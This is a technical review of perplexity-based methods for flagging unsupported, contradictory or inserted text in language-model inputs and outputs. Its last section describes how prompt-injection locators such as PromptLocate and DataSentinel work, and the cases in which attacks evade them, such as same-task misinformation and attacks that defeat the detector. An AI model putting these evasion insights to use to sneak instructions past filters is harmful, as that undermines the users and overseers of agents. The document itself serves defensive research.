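Subtracting the plain score removes the effect of fluency only if that score estimates p(Y) well, and often it doesn't. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of p(Y) "vary wildly" because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not trained to score excerpts without preceding text. They get a steadier estimate by keeping a short neutral lead-in. To score "it was crowded" after "The bar closed because", they compare its probability there with its probability after "because" alone. Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, prompted language models to state probabilities and found that the base rate p(Y) was the main obstacle to estimating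 PMI on two of three datasets.

A tester can isolate the effect of the facts by keeping the template and any question in both passes and removing only the facts from one. Nandwani and colleagues kept the earlier turns of a conversation in both passes and got an AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.861 when they left those turns out of both.

Xie and colleagues warn that a summarisation model may give almost every token a probability near zero when the document is empty, so they hid only the sentences relevant to the summary. On one set of news summaries, this gave a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, compared with 0.55 when they hid the whole document.

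In *CoP*, She, Geng and colleagues (2022) object that a document full of gaps is odd text, so fluency still affects the comparison. They leave the document whole and, in the second pass, add the summary to the input. A token that becomes much more probable once the summary is added was hard to predict from the document, so they treat it as suspect. Without any training, this method had an average F1 (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where higher is better) of 63.5 for identifying inconsistent words, compared with 58.9 for the model's ordinary probabilities.

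*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives a formula that explains why the baseline matters. If P* stands for the true probabilities and p for the scorer's, the summed gap splits into three parts:

summed gap = information + repair − loss

- information = ln P*(Y | X) − ln P*(Y), the amount that the facts really reveal about the text
- repair = ln P*(Y) − ln p(Y), the amount by which the scorer underestimated the text before it had any context
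- loss = ln P*(Y | X) − ln p(Y | X), the amount by which it still underestimates the text after reading the facts

A context with no information about the text can lower its perplexity only by correcting a poor starting estimate. For instance, any page of a pharmacology handbook will make drug names more probable, even if it confirms none of the doses in the text. This suggests using an unrelated page from the same corpus as the baseline instead of an empty context. Much of the correction would then occur in both passes, and the remaining difference would depend more on the information in the facts.

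### How *ConSens* turns the gap into a score

Vankov and colleagues built their score, ConSens, to check whether an answer relies on the documents that a model received. They compute the answer's perplexity with an empty context, P_E, and with the real one, P_C, and take the logarithm of the ratio:

r = ln( P_E / P_C )

With the standard definition of perplexity, r would be exactly the context gap. They then scale it to lie between −1 and 1:

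ConSens = 2 / (1 + e^(−r)) − 1 = (P_E − P_C) / (P_E + P_C)

The score is 0 if the context makes no difference. The scaling compresses large effects, since a 21-fold fall in perplexity gives 0.91 and a 210-fold fall gives only 0.99. Vankov and colleagues therefore warn that a document with twice another's score doesn't have twice the effect. The scaling preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't affect the AUC.

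Their worked example is the answer about David Baker, which the word filter reduces to "biochemist", "computational" and "biologist". The words it drops tend to be about as probable with the context as without it, so keeping them would pull the score towards zero. The table gives the remaining words' perplexities with an empty context, a sentence about a David Baker who designs proteins, the meaningless sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and a sentence about a footballer called David Baker.

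| Context | "biochemist" | "computational" | "biologist" | ConSens as printed | ConSens recalculated | With logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 4,814 | 7,117 | 1.61 | – | – | – |
| Protein designer | 264 | 294 | 1.72 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Meaningless sentence | 3,099 | 14,517 | 2.01 | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| Footballer | 234,191 | 61,734 | 1.63 | −0.94 | −0.92 | −0.77 |

For the protein sentence, the three perplexities average 186, and the empty context gives 3,978. Their difference divided by their sum is 3,792 / 4,164, or 0.91. The same calculation gives −0.19 and −0.92 for the other two sentences, but the paper reports −0.10 and −0.94. The signs agree, but rounding can't explain the mismatch.

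The meaningless sentence shows that irrelevant text can push the score away from zero, so small negative values don't necessarily indicate a conflict. The footballer's large negative value doesn't necessarily indicate one either, because the two sentences are about different men with the same name and can both be true. A retriever that fetches facts about the wrong David Baker could therefore make an accurate passage look like a contradiction.

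### One rare word can take over the average

Averaging surprisals instead, as in the last column of the table, lowers the protein sentence's score from 0.91 to 0.76, because the easily predicted "biologist" then counts for a third of the result. The word has almost no effect on ConSens, where it contributes 1.61 to a total of 11,933 for the empty context.

This gives a rare word far too much weight, even if it seems useful for a word like "biologist", which reveals little about whether the answer relies on the context. Suppose the answer also contained an unusual surname with a perplexity of 100,000 whether or not the scorer had read the protein sentence. The ConSens score would fall from 0.91 to 0.05, because the surname would make up most of both averages. With surprisals, the score would fall only from 0.76 to 0.64. Averaging perplexities therefore brings back the confound that the second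 pass was meant to remove, so a tester who wants to compare whole passages should average logarithms.

### The three *ConSens* experiments

Vankov and colleagues first compared different answers to the same question. Each example in their dataset, WikiEval, has a question, a Wikipedia excerpt and two ChatGPT answers, one generated with the excerpt and one without it. The average score was 0.83 for answers generated with the excerpt and −0.34 for the others, and the score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.92. Answers generated without the excerpt can still be true, so this experiment tests reliance on the excerpt rather than accuracy.

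The second experiment kept the answer fixed and changed the context. GPT-4o wrote 657 questions, each based on two consecutive sentences of a biomedical abstract, and answered them with the whole abstract in view. Vankov and colleagues then scored each answer with the full abstract and again without those two sentences. The average score fell from 0.95 to 0.27, and the AUC was 0.93. The lower average is still positive, which shows how much an abstract on the right topic can raise a score even without those sentences.

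The third experiment imitated a RAG system. For each question, the retriever fetched the three most similar abstracts, and GPT-4o answered from all three in random order. The three included the question's source abstract in 88% of cases, and the analysis used only these cases. Vankov and colleagues left out each abstract in turn and scored the answer with the other two. Leaving out the source abstract gave the lowest score 89% of the time. The average score was 0.77 with the source abstract present and 0.06 without it, and the AUC was 0.88.

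Two other measures were run on the same examples. In one, GPT-4 Turbo listed the answer's main points and checked how many the context supported. The other was the similarity between numerical representations of the answer and the context, which mostly reflects whether the two share a topic.

| Experiment | ConSens AUC | GPT-4 Turbo judge AUC | Similarity AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with and without the excerpt | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
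| Two critical sentences removed | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| One of three abstracts removed | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

ConSens did about as well as the judge in two experiments and much better in the third, using a scorer with only 1 billion parameters. It also did better than similarity, which suggests that it measures more than a shared topic.

The experiments provide less evidence on whether the second pass is worth the extra computation. In the two that changed the context, each answer's P_E stays the same, so conditional perplexity alone would always pick the same context as ConSens for that answer. Subtracting the plain score can help there only because the AUC also compares scores across different answers. The WikiEval experiment is closer to screening a corpus, because the texts differ, but the paper doesn't report an AUC for conditional perplexity alone in that experiment. None of the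 three experiments was designed to test contradictions, so the footballer example is the only conflicting context the paper scores.

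## How well the score tells supported from unsupported text

In 2020, Lee and colleagues gathered 142 scientific claims about COVID-19, 101 of them false, and 340 social and political claims rated by the fact-checking website PolitiFact, 263 of them false. For each claim, a search program picked three sentences of evidence, from research papers for the scientific claims and from PolitiFact's sources for the others. They then briefly trained GPT-2 on all the evidence together. They classified a claim as false if its perplexity exceeded a threshold, which was between 15 and 24 depending on the claims used to set it.

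The perplexity method labelled 75.4% of the scientific claims and 74.4% of the PolitiFact claims correctly. Systems trained on older fact-checking data reached at most 64.8% on the scientific claims, though one reached 80.3% on the PolitiFact claims, which resembled its training data. But most of the claims were false, so labelling every claim false would have been right for 71.1% of the scientific claims and 77.4% of the PolitiFact claims, the second of which is better than the perplexity method's result. The method's figures are also slightly inflated, because Lee and colleagues tried several lengths of training and reported the best result.

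### One threshold from a few labelled claims

In 2021, Lee and colleagues dropped the extra training and put the evidence before the claim. They set one threshold using 2, 10 or 50 labelled claims, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over three random draws. They used slightly revised COVID-19 sets and 6,666 claims from FEVER, a dataset built by altering Wikipedia sentences. For comparison, they trained several language models of similar size to classify claims from the same few examples.

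The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. A detector that gives every claim the same label scores poorly on this measure.

| Method | COVID-19, scientific | COVID-19, social and political | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commoner label for every claim | 37.0 | 43.6 | 33.3 |
| Best trained classifier, 50 examples | 53.6 | 45.3 | 48.4 |
| BERT pseudo-perplexity, 50 examples | 61.1 | 54.7 | 56.9 |
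| GPT-2 perplexity, 2 examples | 64.4 | 53.6 | 57.5 |
| GPT-2 perplexity, 10 examples | 68.6 | 55.1 | 57.0 |
| GPT-2 perplexity, 50 examples | 73.8 | 59.9 | 64.7 |

The trained classifiers each had more than 100 million adjustable parameters, while the perplexity method had one, so this comparison mainly shows that 50 examples are too few to train a classifier of that kind. It doesn't show that the perplexity method is accurate, and on the social and political claims the method was again less accurate than calling every claim unsupported (73.6% against 77.4%). *Aggregating Pairwise Semantic Differences for Few-Shot Claim Veracity Classification* (2022) later reported that another method, also given few examples, did significantly better than a perplexity-based classifier on two datasets.

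A more useful experiment removed the evidence. With the largest GPT-2 and 50 examples, accuracy on FEVER fell from 73.7% to 56.7%, so it depended mostly on the evidence. Accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 73.4% on the scientific claims, and from 72.8% to 72.0% on the social and political ones, even though the evidence for the latter came from PolitiFact's own written justifications. GPT-2 predates COVID-19 but could still assign high perplexity to some claims about it, such as one from the 2020 set about treating the disease with warm socks, mustard patches and goose fat. Much of the success on COVID-19 claims therefore seems to come from false claims being strange sentences, which is the fluency effect that the context gap subtracts.

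FEVER is the better test of the evidence, but it doesn't isolate contradiction. The dataset labels claims that the evidence refutes separately from claims on which there is not enough information. Lee and colleagues merged the two into one "unsupported" class, drawing half of it from each, because a fact-checker would want to look at both. Supported claims made up the other half of the test. A detector that passed every supported claim, flagged every claim without enough information and missed every refuted one would have scored 75%, which is more than the largest GPT-2 achieved. The result therefore doesn't show any ability to recognise contradictions.

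Lee and colleagues also suggested using the score to decide which claims a person should check first. On both COVID-19 sets, more than 80% of the top-ranked claims were unsupported at every cutoff they tested. Checking in random order would have given 59% for the scientific claims and 77% for the social and political claims, so the ranking helped substantially with the first set but only slightly with the second.

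### Unsupported sentences in RAG answers

Bouke ran a much more thorough test in 2026, with newer scorers and with answers that language models had written from supplied documents. A sentence in such an answer is unsupported if the documents don't back it up, whether or not it happens to be true. He used three collections with existing labels:

| Collection | Texts | Sentences | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
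| RAGTruth | 600 summaries, descriptions of structured data and answers to questions | 4,191 | 534 |
| TofuEval | 884 summaries of parts of 50 meetings | 2,415 | 446 |
| RAGBench | 598 short answers to questions in six subject areas | 2,951 | 776 |

Bouke assigned each source document, with all its answers, either to the 60% used for development or to the 40% used for testing. Otherwise, a classifier could recognise test answers from wording they share with development answers drawn from the same document. The RAGTruth test portion had 1,591 sentences, 213 of them unsupported. The TofuEval test portion had only 20 meetings, so its results are less certain.

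He scored the RAGTruth answers with six models, and the answers in the other two collections with only the largest. None of the models had written any of the answers. Both passes included the question before the answer, but only one included the documents. The table shows the AUC for individual sentences in RAGTruth.

| Scorer | Conditional perplexity | Context gap | Combined classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
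| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.602 | 0.717 | 0.741 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.663 | 0.733 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.657 | 0.745 | 0.773 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 0.597 | 0.717 | 0.744 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.626 | 0.721 | 0.744 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.666 | 0.722 | 0.746 |

Conditional perplexity is a weak detector here. Its AUC is only 0.04 to 0.11 higher than that of a score that just counted the tokens in each sentence, which was about 0.55. The context gap does better than conditional perplexity with every scorer, by 0.056 to 0.120, and its lowest AUC in the table, 0.717, is above the highest for conditional perplexity, 0.666. The *ConSens* experiments left open whether the gap's second pass is worth the extra computing, and on this evidence it clearly is. Two passes through the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model need roughly a fifth of the computing of one pass through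 the 14-billion one, so a tester with limited computing should add a second pass before moving to a larger scorer.

A gap with an AUC of 0.745 is only a moderate detector, since it ranks about one in four pairs of supported and unsupported sentences incorrectly.

The combined classifier in the last column adds several features to the gap. Bouke divided the documents into five chunks and scored the answer again with each chunk removed in turn, measuring how far the probabilities of each sentence fell or shifted. The classifier learns from the development portion how to weight these measurements together with perplexity and length. The extra passes add little accuracy, since the gap alone reaches 0.745 and the combined classifier 0.773, but they show which chunk a sentence seems to depend on. Three annotators checked that chunk for each of 120 supported sentences and found that it fully or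 partly supported the sentence in 82.5% of cases.

### Judging an answer by its sentences

This data clearly shows that a long text can dilute a single error, as in the invented passage about *The Magic Flute*. Bouke scored each sentence by its own gap and compared this with scoring it by the average gap of its whole answer. With the 14-billion-parameter scorer, using each sentence's own gap raised the AUC from 0.690 to 0.745 on RAGTruth, from 0.668 to 0.700 on TofuEval and from 0.535 to 0.603 on RAGBench.

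Sentence scores also help detect whether an answer contains any unsupported sentence. On RAGTruth, judging each answer by its average gap gave an AUC of 0.736, while judging it by its lowest sentence gap gave 0.814. On TofuEval, the same change improved the AUC from 0.608 to 0.697. The improvements on RAGBench (from 0.604 to 0.643) and for the smaller scorers on RAGTruth could be due to chance. The whole-answer score in this comparison left out the word filter of *ConSens*, so these figures don't show that sentence scores would beat that method as published.

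### Additions and contradictions

RAGTruth's annotators marked whether an unsupported sentence adds information that the documents don't mention or contradicts them. The combined classifier separated additions from supported sentences with an AUC of 0.770, and contradictions from supported sentences with an AUC of 0.777. Bouke concludes that the same signal captures both.

It is a little surprising that contradictions were not easier to detect than invented details, because the documents should make a contradicting word less probable and barely change the probability of an invented detail. One likely reason is that a contradicting sentence usually shares its subject and most of its words with the document, so most of its tokens become more probable and mask the drop in the contradicting one. The classifier also uses perplexity, length and several measures that ignore the direction of a change,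 so these two figures are weak evidence of how well the gap works on its own.

The two values are close, which also suggests that the classifier gives additions and contradictions similar scores. A reviewer can use it to identify unsupported sentences, but probably not to tell whether a sentence is an addition or a contradiction.

### What the scorer already remembers

RAGBench gave the worst results, with an AUC of 0.603 for the gap and 0.634 for the combined classifier. Bouke attributes this mainly to the scorer's memory, since a supported sentence has a small gap if the scorer could already predict it. The combined classifier reached 0.800 on the questions in RAGTruth, so the question format does not explain the poor results.

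But memory can't be the whole explanation. Two verifiers trained to check statements against documents had AUCs of only 0.647 and 0.650 on RAGBench, and neither uses a subtraction that memory could cancel. A language model prompted to judge the text reached 0.714, far below its 0.853 on RAGTruth. RAGBench also had the longest documents, and the length limit cut off part of the text in 23.4% of cases. Most of the sample came from biomedical questions, which may be hard to judge. The experiment doesn't separate these possible causes.

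Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) measured memory more cleanly in *Truth in Contrast* by giving the models no evidence. They used models of up to 14 billion parameters to score 48,680 short true and false statements in eight languages. Plain perplexity had an AUC of 0.72 in English but 0.58 in Thai and 0.56 in Hindi, and it averaged 0.64 across all eight languages.

The English figure is higher than any that Bouke got from conditional perplexity with the documents supplied. The two sets of texts are too different to compare closely, but perplexity can evidently achieve a good AUC on well-known facts without the established facts being supplied. Anyone who tests conditional perplexity on a new subject should therefore repeat the test with the facts removed, as Lee and colleagues did. A high AUC can also mislead about which words produce the difference in perplexity. Prins and colleagues found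 no correlation between how often a model ranked two nearly identical sentences correctly and how much of the perplexity difference came from the words that made one of them wrong.

Srey and colleagues also compared two conditions, scoring each statement once after a phrase that introduced it as factual and once after a phrase that introduced it as non-factual. Alone, the two scores had average AUCs of 0.63 and 0.60, while the difference between them had an average AUC of 0.69. As with the context gap, the statement's wording affects both scores, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels its effect.

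In their results, the contrast also worked better in models trained only to predict text (AUC 0.74) than in models further trained to follow instructions and prompted as chatbots (0.65). All six of Bouke's scorers were instruction-following models. A model trained only to predict text might be a better scorer, but neither study tested this with established facts placed before the text.

Conditional perplexity is less reliable when the facts have changed since the scorer was trained. Suppose a hospital has lowered its standard dose of a drug. A passage with the new dose agrees with the established facts but contradicts what the scorer learned in training, so it may have higher perplexity than a passage with the old dose. The gap between perplexity with and without the facts should work better here, because the facts make the new dose more probable even if the old dose remains more probable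 still.

### Trained verifiers and a model as judge

Bouke compared his scores with five other methods on the same sentences. The first is a model trained to decide whether one text implies another, applied to each chunk of the documents. AlignScore and MiniCheck are trained to check statements against evidence. ContextCite removes many random combinations of chunks and estimates how much each chunk contributed to a sentence. For the last method, he asked a 14-billion-parameter language model whether the documents supported the sentence, and used the probability of its answer as the score. The table gives the AUC of the best version of each method.

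| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| Combined classifier, 14-billion scorer | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| Context gap, 14-billion scorer | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Implication model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |

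The judge was the most accurate on all three collections, and by a wide margin on the meeting summaries. On RAGTruth, it ranked a supported and an unsupported sentence in the wrong order about 15% of the time, compared with about 25% for the gap.

The usual justification for the gap is that the score needs less computation than the judge, but the large saving comes with a lower AUC. With the smallest scorer, the method needed about 429 billion arithmetic operations per sentence, roughly one forty-seventh of the judge's 20,376 billion, and had an AUC of 0.717. The combined classifier reaches 0.773 only with the 14-billion-parameter scorer and five extra passes, which bring the total to 17,897 billion operations, only slightly fewer than the judge needs.

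MiniCheck further weakens the argument about computation. When it read the full documents, it reached an AUC of 0.831 with 717 billion operations per sentence. That is less than twice as many operations as the least demanding gap needed and about a twenty-fifth as many as the combined classifier needed, and MiniCheck was more accurate than either. The gap's remaining advantage is that it needs no verifier. MiniCheck was trained on labelled examples and may transfer poorly to subjects or languages they didn't cover, whereas any language model that reports token probabilities can compute a gap.

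The gap can also be used alongside a verifier. When Bouke added his measurements to the weaker methods, their AUCs on RAGTruth rose by 0.03 to 0.07. The implication model gained the most, rising from 0.721 to 0.793. The measurements did not improve the judge or the version of MiniCheck that read the full documents, and on TofuEval they lowered the judge's AUC from 0.881 to 0.851. So there seems little reason to compute the gap if a strong verifier is available and affordable. Bouke recommends using the gap to choose which sentences a person should review first, and advises against letting it block text without supervision.

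### When people don't say what follows

All of these probability-based methods assume that supported text is more probable than unsupported text. This may not always hold, because language models are trained to predict what people write next, and people seldom state what they have just made obvious. For example, hardly anyone would follow "I have two cats" with "I have a cat", even though the first sentence implies the second.

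Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested a theory based on this observation, which predicts that sentences implied by the preceding text should be improbable. They used sentence pairs from four general datasets and models from GPT-2 to the largest Llama 2. Implied sentences instead tended to be more probable than others, and the models that predicted ordinary text best showed this pattern most strongly. The pattern also held when they removed the contradictions and compared implied sentences only with neutral ones.

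In samples of books, news, reviews and other web text, between 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences followed from the five sentences before them. That is rare, but far more common than the theory predicted. A suggested explanation is that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows, for emphasis or to sum up an argument.

The assumption therefore generally holds, but the exceptions matter for fact-checking. In artificial test sentences about numbers, and about "and" and "or", the pattern mostly reversed, with implied sentences less probable than the others. Doses, dates and quantities are among the facts a tester would most want to check, so it would be sensible to try the scorer on some known right and wrong numbers from the subject before relying on it to check others.

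### Negation

Negation is a hard case for any score that responds to shared vocabulary, because a single "not" can reverse a sentence while leaving all its other tokens in place. In 2020, Lee and colleagues reported that their method made mistakes when the evidence simply negated the claim. One false claim in their test was that taking ibuprofen worsens the symptoms of COVID-19, and the best evidence found for it was a statement that there was no current evidence that ibuprofen worsens the course of the disease. That statement contained nearly all the words of the claim, so it presumably made the claim more probable under the language model.

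In 2021, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of negation on scientific claims about COVID-19. They made a second version of each claim by replacing verbs such as "is" and "can" with "is not" and "can not", or the reverse. They kept the evidence the same and swapped the label. With a threshold set from two examples, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 66.75% to 52.98%, and its macro-F1 fell by 13.40 points to 50.99.

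These results are close to chance. Every claim in the enlarged set has a partner with the opposite label, so a detector that ignored "not" would get one of each pair right and score 50%. Lee and colleagues note that the perplexities of a claim and its negation differed by 122 on average, which shows that GPT-2 responded to the change. But 122 is the average absolute difference, and the accuracy suggests that the difference was in the wrong direction almost as often as the right one. Other methods also had trouble with negation. A trained classifier scored 46.75% on the enlarged set, and some of the best systems from a fact-checking competition had earlier lost up to 29 points on negated claims.

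Larger models did not solve the problem at first. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) gave models unfinished statements such as "An expectorant isn't a type of" and measured how much weight their top predictions gave to words that would make the statement false, such as "medicine". The smallest GPT-Neo model, with 125 million parameters, made the fewest such errors. The error score was 0.083 for a related model with 6 billion parameters and 0.172 for GPT-3, with 175 billion.

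In one variation, Truong and colleagues put the positive statement ("An expectorant is a type of medicine") before the negated one. Errors rose sharply because the models tended to repeat the word they had just processed. This setup closely resembles the use of conditional perplexity when an established fact is followed by a sentence that denies it, so the fact could make the denial look more probable. Training to follow instructions helped the models judge whether one sentence implied another, but did not help them complete sentences. Truong and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for newer models.

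Part of that warning has proved right. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". They counted how often a model that had answered the first question correctly gave the same answer to the second. Among three versions of Gemma 3, the larger models made this mistake less often, with rates of 61% at 4 billion parameters, 53% at 12 billion and 37% at 27 billion.

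The problem persists. The eight models repeated their original answers at rates from 37% to 71%, with 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Repetition was more common when a model had been more confident of its original answer. This is worrying for conditional perplexity, which relies on established facts to make the right answer more probable. But Yoon and colleagues tested the answers that models write, and a model that writes the wrong answer may still assign useful probabilities to a given text.

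In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the probabilities of two possible next words, one right for the negated prompt and the other right for the same prompt without "not". The right word was the more probable one in 92% to 97% of cases for prompts without "not", but in only 45% to 58% for negated prompts, about what guessing would give.

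Yet in more than 95% of pairs, adding "not" shifted the balance between the two words in the right direction, but the shift was too small to change which word was more likely. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the failure to late stages of the models' processing that favour words commonly found together. Disabling some of these stages raised one model's accuracy on negated prompts from 45% to 66%.

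This fits the earlier evidence that comparing two scores is more informative than using one. A tester might compute the context gap for a suspicious sentence and for its negation, then check which one's perplexity the facts lower more. None of these studies tried that, and none of the 2026 tests scored a negated passage after a set of established facts. The most direct measurement is still the drop of more than 13 points reported in 2021, which came from a scorer with 117 million parameters.

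### From honest errors to inserted passages

These experiments used public claims and the mistakes of language models. On inserted passages, the context gap should still work better than conditional perplexity, and sentence scores should still work better than whole-text scores, because both advantages depend on arithmetic and not on who wrote the text. Negation will also remain a problem, since a scorer that mishandles "not" will miss some contradictions no matter who wrote them.

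The accuracy figures are less likely to hold for text written to evade a detector, because nobody wrote the test sentences with one in mind. Many of the false COVID-19 claims were odd enough for GPT-2 to pick out without evidence, but a hostile passage need not be odd. Bouke says his method addresses an honest system that occasionally drifts from its sources, and he did not test it against deliberate evasion.

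A RAG answer is supposed to contain only what its documents support, so any unsupported sentence is a fault. But a new document in a corpus is often valuable because it contains something that the established facts don't. If a hospital adds a report of a newly discovered side effect, the existing guidelines can't support it, and its sentences may have the same small gap as sentences about an invented side effect. A detector tuned to find unsupported sentences would flag both.

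Screening a corpus therefore requires telling contradictions from harmless additions, and none of these experiments tested how well the score does that. FEVER labels the two separately, but Lee and colleagues merged them. RAGTruth also labels them separately, but Bouke compared each kind of unsupported sentence only with supported ones.

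## Finding where an inserted passage begins and ends

If most of a document is genuine, the tester can treat the text around a suspect passage as the established facts and measure how well the passage fits them. This suits a web page with one hostile comment or a guideline with one added paragraph, where discarding the whole document would also discard the genuine part. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of losing a 50-page financial report because of a single inserted sentence.

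### Predicting the stretch, and predicting what follows it

Let E be the text before the suspect stretch, C the stretch itself and L the text after it. The most direct measurement is the surprisal of C given E, which is conditional perplexity with E as the established facts. If the location of C is unknown, software can average the surprisal over short windows and flag the window with the highest average. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a filter of this kind and warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may cause false alarms because their perplexity is naturally high.

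The tester can instead measure how well the scorer predicts L with and without C in front of it. The difference, ln p(L | E) − ln p(L | E, C), is the summed context gap of L with its sign reversed and C in the role of the facts, so the effect of rare words in L largely cancels here too. By the symmetry of pointwise mutual information, a perfectly consistent scorer would give

ln p(L | E) − ln p(L | E, C) = ln p(C | E) − ln p(C | E, L)

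The comparison therefore also measures how much less probable C becomes when the scorer has the text on both sides of it.

### How *PromptLocate* finds an injected prompt

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the effect on later text to locate injected prompts in three steps. An injected prompt contains an instruction meant to redirect a language model, often followed by data for the model to process.

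The software first splits each sentence into segments, because an insertion can start in the middle of a sentence, although using whole sentences would be simpler. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the software starts a new segment wherever the embeddings of two neighbouring words point in sufficiently different directions. In a test with insertions at random positions, 72% of the segments with inserted text contained only inserted text, compared with 55% when using whole sentences. The segments averaged 10.8 words.

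The next step uses a detector called DataSentinel to look for injected instructions. It asks a specially trained language model to repeat a secret string and ignore the text that follows. If the string is missing from the reply, something in the text has probably redirected the model. DataSentinel works well on whole documents, but it missed 81% of contaminated segments when given them one at a time. Extra training on segments lowered the miss rate only to 63%. *PromptLocate* therefore tests groups of segments. Starting from the first segment, it finds the shortest run that the detector flags and marks the last segment of that run as contaminated. It then removes that segment and repeats the search until the detector no longer flags the remaining text.

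This tends to miss the data that follows an instruction, because the data may not redirect anything by itself. For this, Jia and colleagues compute a contextual inconsistency score:

score = ln p(later text | earlier clean text) − ln p(later text | earlier clean text + candidate segments)

Both contexts also include the user's instruction. GPT-2 computes the probabilities, and this scoring step adds little to the running time. On a 76-word sample, the search with the detector took 9.95 seconds and scoring took 0.10 seconds.

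Suppose a programme note for *The Magic Flute* has seven segments. Segments 1 and 2 are about the opera, the detector has found an instruction in segment 3, segments 4 and 5 are about printer cartridges, and segments 6 and 7 return to the opera. The log-probabilities below are invented.

| Candidate | Later text | Log-probability without the candidate | Log-probability with the candidate | Score |
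|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5, 6, 7 | −96 | −90 | −6 |
| 4, 5 | 6, 7 | −52 | −57 | +5 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 7 | −27 | −25 | −2 |

The score for segment 4 alone is negative because segment 4 makes segment 5, which is also about cartridges, more probable. The score for segments 4 and 5 together is +5, so the rest of the note is about 148 times as probable without them. A passage usually helps to predict what follows by introducing names or a subject. But an inserted passage on a different subject makes more text on that subject probable and a return to the original subject less probable. A positive score is therefore a sign that the candidate doesn't belong.

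But a legitimate note about parking at the theatre could also score +5. The score measures only how badly two stretches of text fit together, and because the threshold is zero, even a small accidental difference counts. *PromptLocate* therefore computes it only for text that follows a detected instruction. It then chooses the shortest candidate that has a positive score and whose removal leaves text that the detector passes. If no candidate qualifies, it marks everything up to the next detected instruction or the end of the document.

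### How well it works, and on what

Jia and colleagues tested *PromptLocate* on OpenPromptInjection, a benchmark with seven language tasks such as spam detection and summarisation. Each task served both as the user's task and as the injected one, which gave 4,900 contaminated samples for each of seven attacks. *PromptLocate* recovered between 95% and 99% of the injected words on average, and at least 98% of the words it marked were injected.

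Results were less even on AgentDojo, which simulates AI agents that use tools such as email and banking. Precision is the share of marked words that were injected, and recall is the share of injected words that the method marked.

| Setting | Precision | Recall | Attack success before removal | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Travel | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
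| Slack | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Workspace | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

In the Slack setting, *PromptLocate* missed about a quarter of the injected words but removed enough to stop most attacks. Performance on the users' own tasks recovered only from 0.62 to 0.71, compared with 0.90 with no attack, possibly because some injected words remained.

It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from the contextual inconsistency score. On OpenPromptInjection, leaving out the scoring step lowered the overlap between marked and injected text from 0.97 to 0.89 (1 is a perfect match). But the injected prompts in that test came at the end of the document, so the right answer was to mark everything after the instruction, which the method does by default when no candidate qualifies. With injected prompts at random positions, leaving out the step lowered the overlap from 0.92 to 0.83. This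 is better evidence that the score helps, though Jia and colleagues didn't test the default rule without the score.

Documents that already come in separate units, such as sets of customer reviews, don't need the segmentation step. Jia and colleagues tested the method on 30 products, each with seven genuine reviews and three that together carried an injected prompt. Under one attack, the method flagged 1% of the genuine reviews and missed 2% of the others. The corresponding rates for DataSentinel, applied to each review separately, were 60% and 69%.

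The detector remains a weak point. *PromptLocate* kept an overlap of at least 0.86 against eight attacks designed to evade its steps, but this test assumed someone had already identified the document as contaminated. If an attack gets past the detector at that stage, the search for the injected prompt never starts. Datta and colleagues report an attack against which DataSentinel failed every time. Their method, SONAR, uses verifiers to score whether sentences support or contradict each other and the user's request. It then removes sentences that don't fit, along with closely related neighbours.

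*PromptLocate* did badly on web pages, averaging 0.173 out of 1 in tests reported in *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The score is the number of correctly marked segments divided by the number that were either marked or contaminated. Much of the trouble came from DataSentinel, which flagged at least 95% of the clean pages in four of five categories. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge suspicious parts of a page instead. When GPT-4o saw only those parts, it missed 49.7% of the contaminated pages in one collection and flagged 54.8% of the clean ones in another. With the rest of the page supplied, these rates fell to 1.2% and 1.3%. The result supports the idea that the surrounding text is useful evidence, although GPT-4o gave a judgement rather than token probabilities.

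Jia and colleagues acknowledge the most important failure for fact-checking, which occurs when the attacker's task is the same as the user's. The attacker then needs no extra instruction, and the attack becomes ordinary misinformation. Their example is a favourable book review with an added complaint about the plot, submitted to a system that judges whether reviews are positive. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) also found in *PIArena* that many defences stop working in this situation.

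The contextual inconsistency score would probably not help here even without the detector. Suppose segments 4 and 5 of the programme note falsely state that *The Magic Flute* premiered in 1891. Because they share the subject and vocabulary of the later segments, they probably make those segments more likely, which makes the score negative. The score is better at finding off-topic text than factual errors about the topic.

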